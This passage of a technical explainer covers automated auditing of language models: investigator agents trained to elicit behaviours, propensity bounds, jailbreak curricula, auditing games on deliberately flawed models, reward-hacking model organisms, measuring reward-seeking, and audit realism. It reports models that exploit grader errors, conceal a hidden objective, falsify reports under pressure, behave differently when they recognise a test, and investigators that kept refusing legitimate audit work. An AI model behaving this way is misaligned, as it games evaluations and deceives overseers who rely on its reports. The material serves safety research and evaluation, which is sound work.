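The judge usually has to read the investigator's prompt as well as the answer, so the investigator can also learn to write text aimed at the judge. The stress tests for graders apply here too.

### Transluce's investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, a paper from Transluce and several universities, built these goals into the training objective. In the simplest version, the auditors choose a piece of text and the investigator looks for a prompt that makes the target write it:

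objective = success + β₁ × variety − β₂ × unnaturalness

Success is the average log-probability that the target writes the chosen text after the prompt. Variety is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many different prompts. Unnaturalness is high when the target assigns the prompt a low probability, so gibberish scores badly.

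The training has three stages:

1. **Supervised training.** The software gives the target ordinary text and records how it continues. It then swaps the two halves and trains the investigator to predict the opening from the continuation. This is cheap because running the target forwards is much easier than working backwards from an answer. In the main test, this stage used a million pairs.
2. **Preference optimisation.** The investigator writes several prompts for each piece of text. The software compares them in pairs and trains the investigator to prefer the one that makes the text more likely. The method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, and it learns from pairs without a separate reward model.
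3. **A search for variety.** The software repeats the preference training, but subtracts a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would already have written. The final investigator is a mixture of the models from all the rounds.

The third stage was necessary because some DPO runs collapsed into asking the target to repeat the text. The new reward for a prompt is:

reward = log-probability of the text − λ × log-probability of the prompt under earlier rounds

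In the main test, λ was 0.5. Suppose an old kind of prompt has a success score of −0.5 and a log-probability of −4 under the earlier rounds. Its reward is −0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5. A new kind of prompt with a lower success score of −1.5 but a log-probability of −20 gets −1.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 8.5. The investigator therefore switches to the new kind, even though the old one works better.

These are the results for 4,096 pieces of text. Success scores closer to zero are better.

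| Investigator | Average success | Best of several attempts | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| DPO (round 1) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All rounds together | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO raised average success but more than halved the variety of prompts. The combined investigator did worse than DPO on a typical attempt but better on its best attempt. That is the right tradeoff for an audit because auditors can discard failed prompts.

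Auditors usually want to find a kind of behaviour rather than an exact piece of text. Li and colleagues therefore trained one model to write responses that fit a description, and a second to find prompts that lead to those responses. Searching for prompts directly worked much worse. With 25 attempts per claim, the combined investigator got Llama-3.1 8B to support 85.2% of 3,600 false claims, most of them common misconceptions. An investigator with only supervised training reached 81.7%, so the later training stages added little on this task.

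With so many attempts, the judge's accuracy matters a great deal. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of innocent responses, and its errors are independent, then 25 attempts produce at least one false find 40% of the time, and 75 attempts do so 78% of the time. In this experiment the target and the judge were the same 8-billion-parameter model. For a separate test on harmful requests, the team added a judge to the reward because an investigator could otherwise earn the reward by eliciting an answer that began agreeably but contained nothing harmful. They also warn that the outside grader they used there produces some false positives. The high success rates show that the search works, but they aren't reliable estimates of how often the target fails.

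### A lower bound on rare behaviour

If a target misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, a group of 64 prompts with one response each has a 0.6% chance of including any misbehavior. In nearly every group, all the responses score zero, and the investigator learns nothing. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, which *3b1b Talent*, a page by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, describes as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a written description.

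The method uses a modified copy of the target that shows the behaviour readily. The investigator writes a prompt, the copy writes a response, and the software calculates how likely the original target would have been to write the same response. Call that probability p, and the copy's own probability for the response q. Suppose for now that the copy always shows the behaviour. The derivation takes two steps:

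rate in the original target ≥ average of (p ÷ q) over the copy's responses

ln(rate) ≥ average of (ln p − ln q) over the copy's responses

The ratio in the first line corrects for differences in how often the copy and the original write each response. If the copy writes a response 500 times as often as the original does, each appearance is weighted by 1/500. The first line uses ≥ instead of = because the original may misbehave in ways that the copy never does. The second line follows because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The second line is less accurate but gives a steadier estimate, since a few huge ratios can dominate the average in the first line.

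For example, if the original target has two possible harmful responses to a prompt, A and B, each with a probability of 0.1%, its true rate of harmful responses to that prompt is 0.2%.

| Responses from the copy | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| A half of the time, B half of the time | 0.20% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.14% |
| Always A | 0.10% |

The bound is exact when the copy misbehaves in the same proportions as the original, and too low otherwise.

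Judges often give a score instead of a yes or no, so the reward for training includes it:

reward = λ × judge's score + ln p − ln q

The average of this reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × score) over the original target's responses. The exponential gives severe responses much more weight than mild ones, so the bound depends on how strongly the behaviour appears as well as how often. The investigator also gets a useful signal from every prompt, even if the original never misbehaves in the sampled responses, because ln p rises as the prompt makes the original more likely to misbehave.

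Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to 3Blue1Brown, this revealed previously unknown failures, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. Calculating the bound requires the target model's exact probabilities, so an outside auditor usually can't use it on a closed model.

A high bound is evidence of a problem, but a low one isn't evidence that the original is safe. The copy may not misbehave in the way the original does, and the bound also gets looser as responses get longer. If the original gives each token 5% less probability than the copy does, the bound for a 200-token response is 0.95²⁰⁰, or 0.0035%, even if the original often writes other responses that are just as harmful.

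The bound also applies to one prompt at a time, and doesn't show how often users write anything like that prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a rare output occurs over a whole distribution of inputs. Searching for inputs that cause the output and then correcting for the search gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were better than plain sampling. But the paper tested only small models and formally defined outputs, and "encourages self-harm" has no formal definition.

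A bound also doesn't explain why the target misbehaves. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues study this by changing 12 features of the environment and estimating how much each affects unsanctioned behaviour. They also take precautions against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to confirm it. An audit risks the same error when it reports a prompt's success rate from the search that found it, because the search favours prompts that succeeded by chance. For WeirdChat, Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the rates by sampling many new responses, and the rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%.

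As a training reward, the bound has had mixed results outside Transluce. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, trained a separate investigator for each of twelve combinations of a prohibited behaviour and a target. With the bound as the reward, the investigators succeeded at a measurable rate in only one. Many of them kept refusing to do the audit at all. But when one investigator trained on eight behaviours together, it could also elicit 39 others, with these average success rates:

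| Target | Trained directly against the target | Trained with the propensity bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% |

One likely reason is that a mixture of easy and hard behaviours gives the investigator something to learn from at the start. Burzyński and colleagues also made their modified copy differently from Transluce, so the failures may be partly due to their choice of copy.

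### Testing auditors on deliberately flawed models

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed a fault. To test whether auditors would catch one, researchers train a model with a known fault and give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. Reinforcement learning is useful for training such a model because many of the faults that worry developers, such as a habit of pleasing the grader, would arise from reinforcement learning.

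Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They invented 52 errors, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and had a language model write news articles, paper abstracts and company memos claiming that reward models make these errors. They trained Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, using example answers followed by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that actually made those errors.

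This second phase did not reward exploiting the remaining five errors, and the team removed example conversations in which any of them could have come up, but the model learned to exploit them too. When a news article in the prompt described new errors, the model also exploited those, and it did so more often than it followed similar articles about the tastes of mathematicians or academic reviewers. So the model had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

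Two other experiments show where this behaviour came from. Without the invented documents, the model exploited the untrained errors much less. Without the example answers, reinforcement learning still produced the general behaviour, but the examples helped by making sure the model tried such answers early.

The model sometimes admitted its aim when asked, so the team also trained it to hide that aim. One of the 52 errors was described as reward models giving very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by flaws in training. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to get the model to admit its aim.

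Four teams then audited the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to show that the model's odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself came from its knowledge of reward-model errors, and list more than 90% of those errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had this knowledge. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often name.

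| Team | Access | Hours of work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after 14 | More than 70 |

The successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Team 4, which had no training data, identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours. Team 3 succeeded without using the weights it was given, so the training data seems to have mattered more than the weights.

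This is encouraging for developers who audit their own models, but less so for outsiders. The result also comes from only one game, in which Teams 1 and 2 were a single team until one member solved the puzzle in 90 minutes and the organisers split the team. The data stated the model's secret outright, and Marks and colleagues point out that this may have made the task unrealistically easy. A real fault would more likely come from thousands of slightly wrong rewards, and no document would describe it.

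*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the idea with a collection of flawed models and an AI agent as the auditor. The agent examines each model 16 times with each set of tools. Its success depends on how the researchers trained the fault into the model, so an auditor that finds a fault in one model may miss the same fault in another. Tools that work well by themselves are less effective when the agent uses them.

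### When reinforcement learning doesn't produce the fault

Making a flawed model can be harder than finding the flaw. EleutherAI wanted models that had learned reward hacking naturally, so it built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each problem had a flawed checker, which gave the reward, and a secure one. The difference between their scores was meant to measure how much the model cheated.

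The team mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many training variations. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. In one run, the gap between the two checkers grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from honest mistakes rather than hacking, because some flawed checkers had too few tests to catch the bugs.

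EleutherAI then trained models on 371 examples of hacking that covered 13 of the loopholes, and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35%. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen rarely tried to find loopholes and exploited fewer than 5%.

Wong and colleagues had no such trouble with Qwen3-4B, which learned to hack in every unmonitored run on difficult problems. This may be because they used a single loophole, whereas EleutherAI's models had to discover many, some of them hard. Anthropic's studies avoided the problem by teaching the model about the faults beforehand, and a team that needs a flawed model should probably do the same.

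### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Anthropic's flawed model pursued whatever it believed a grader would reward. In July 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published a way to measure this tendency in models that nobody had deliberately made flawed (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

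A model's reasoning is a poor guide, because the model may act on such beliefs without writing them down. The team instead changes the beliefs and looks at what happens:

1. Choose two options that exclude each other, such as two ways of writing a loop in Python: a compact "list comprehension" and an ordinary for-loop.
2. Train one copy of the model on invented documents, according to which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops.
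3. Train another copy on documents that state the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when the grader favours for-loops

If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points. A model that follows neither authority has a gap near zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The two authorities must disagree. If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might use comprehensions because it inferred that users like them too, or because it had just read so much about them.

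The team measured several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the corresponding gap stayed small. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

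The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The model's honesty hardly depended on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded at the early checkpoint, but depended heavily on that belief at the late one. Training with a safety reward could likewise produce a model that behaves safely because it expects a safety grader. Such a model would pass any evaluation that it believed was graded for safety.

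Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known faults. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly changed much less. The team also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

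An ordinary model had a gap of 33 points, so a single measurement is hard to interpret, and the method is better for comparing checkpoints. The evidence on how reward-seeking grows also comes from one run of one model. But a developer with access to the weights could repeat the measurement at several points in a safety run. If the gap grew, that would be a reason to distrust any improvement in safety scores.

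### Making an audit look like real use

A reward-seeking model may behave well whenever it recognises an audit, so auditors need scenarios that resemble real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how realistic audits by the tool Petri are. They showed a judge one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and recorded how often the judge mistook the audit for real use. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would make this mistake 50% of the time.

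Petri's auditor model normally has to invent the instructions, tools and program files that the target sees. In 50 audits for reward hacking, the judge mistook such an audit for real use 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate to 32.8%. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't hack significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. Test awareness may have had little effect on hacking, or the target may still have recognised the audits from the remaining clues.

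Real files helped much less when the scenario was implausible. In an audit where the target learned it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the rate stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. The team also reports negative results for chat-based audits.

When Kissane and colleagues compared real users' transcripts with one another, the judge most often mistook the harmful requests for tests. If its realism score were part of the reward, the investigator would learn to avoid the harmful situations that the audit is meant to examine. The company should therefore compare harmful prompts only with real harmful prompts, and harmless prompts only with real harmless ones.

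### What to settle before the audit

The general checklist for starting a run applies to an investigator too, but an audit needs four further checks. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Criterion | Test | Threshold | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target with a known fault | Run 20 audits of a flawed copy, with the fault kept secret | At least 16 find it | Improve the search or the tools |
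| A target without the fault | Run the same 20 audits on the original model | At most 1 reports it | Correct the judge's instructions |
| False-find rate | People read 200 flagged transcripts | They reject at most 10% | Refine the judge on the rejected ones |
| Harmful finds | Take an invented dangerous find through the whole procedure | Everyone involved knows what to do with it | Don't start |

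To make the flawed copy, the company could train a copy of its model to recommend a made-up brand of vitamins to anyone who mentions being tired. This flaw is specific enough to recognise and does no damage if the copy leaks. If the company adjusts the investigator until it finds the flaw, the company then needs to test the investigator on another flawed copy made in a different way.

Even an audit that passes its test produces false reports. Suppose the company checks for 100 possible faults and its model has 10 of them. An audit that finds 80% of real faults and wrongly reports 5% of absent ones will report 8 real faults and 4 or 5 that the model doesn't have. One false report in 20 audits of the original model suggests a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 25%. People should therefore confirm each fault on new responses before it is corrected.

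The rule for harmful finds should state who may read them, where the company stores them, how soon it tells the target's developer, and what it may publish. The answers depend on the find. Transluce published more than 175,000 transcripts, some of them disturbing, so that other researchers could study the behaviour. But for a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon, the company should publish at most a general description and a success rate. It should protect the trained investigator just as carefully, because anyone who copies it can produce more such prompts.
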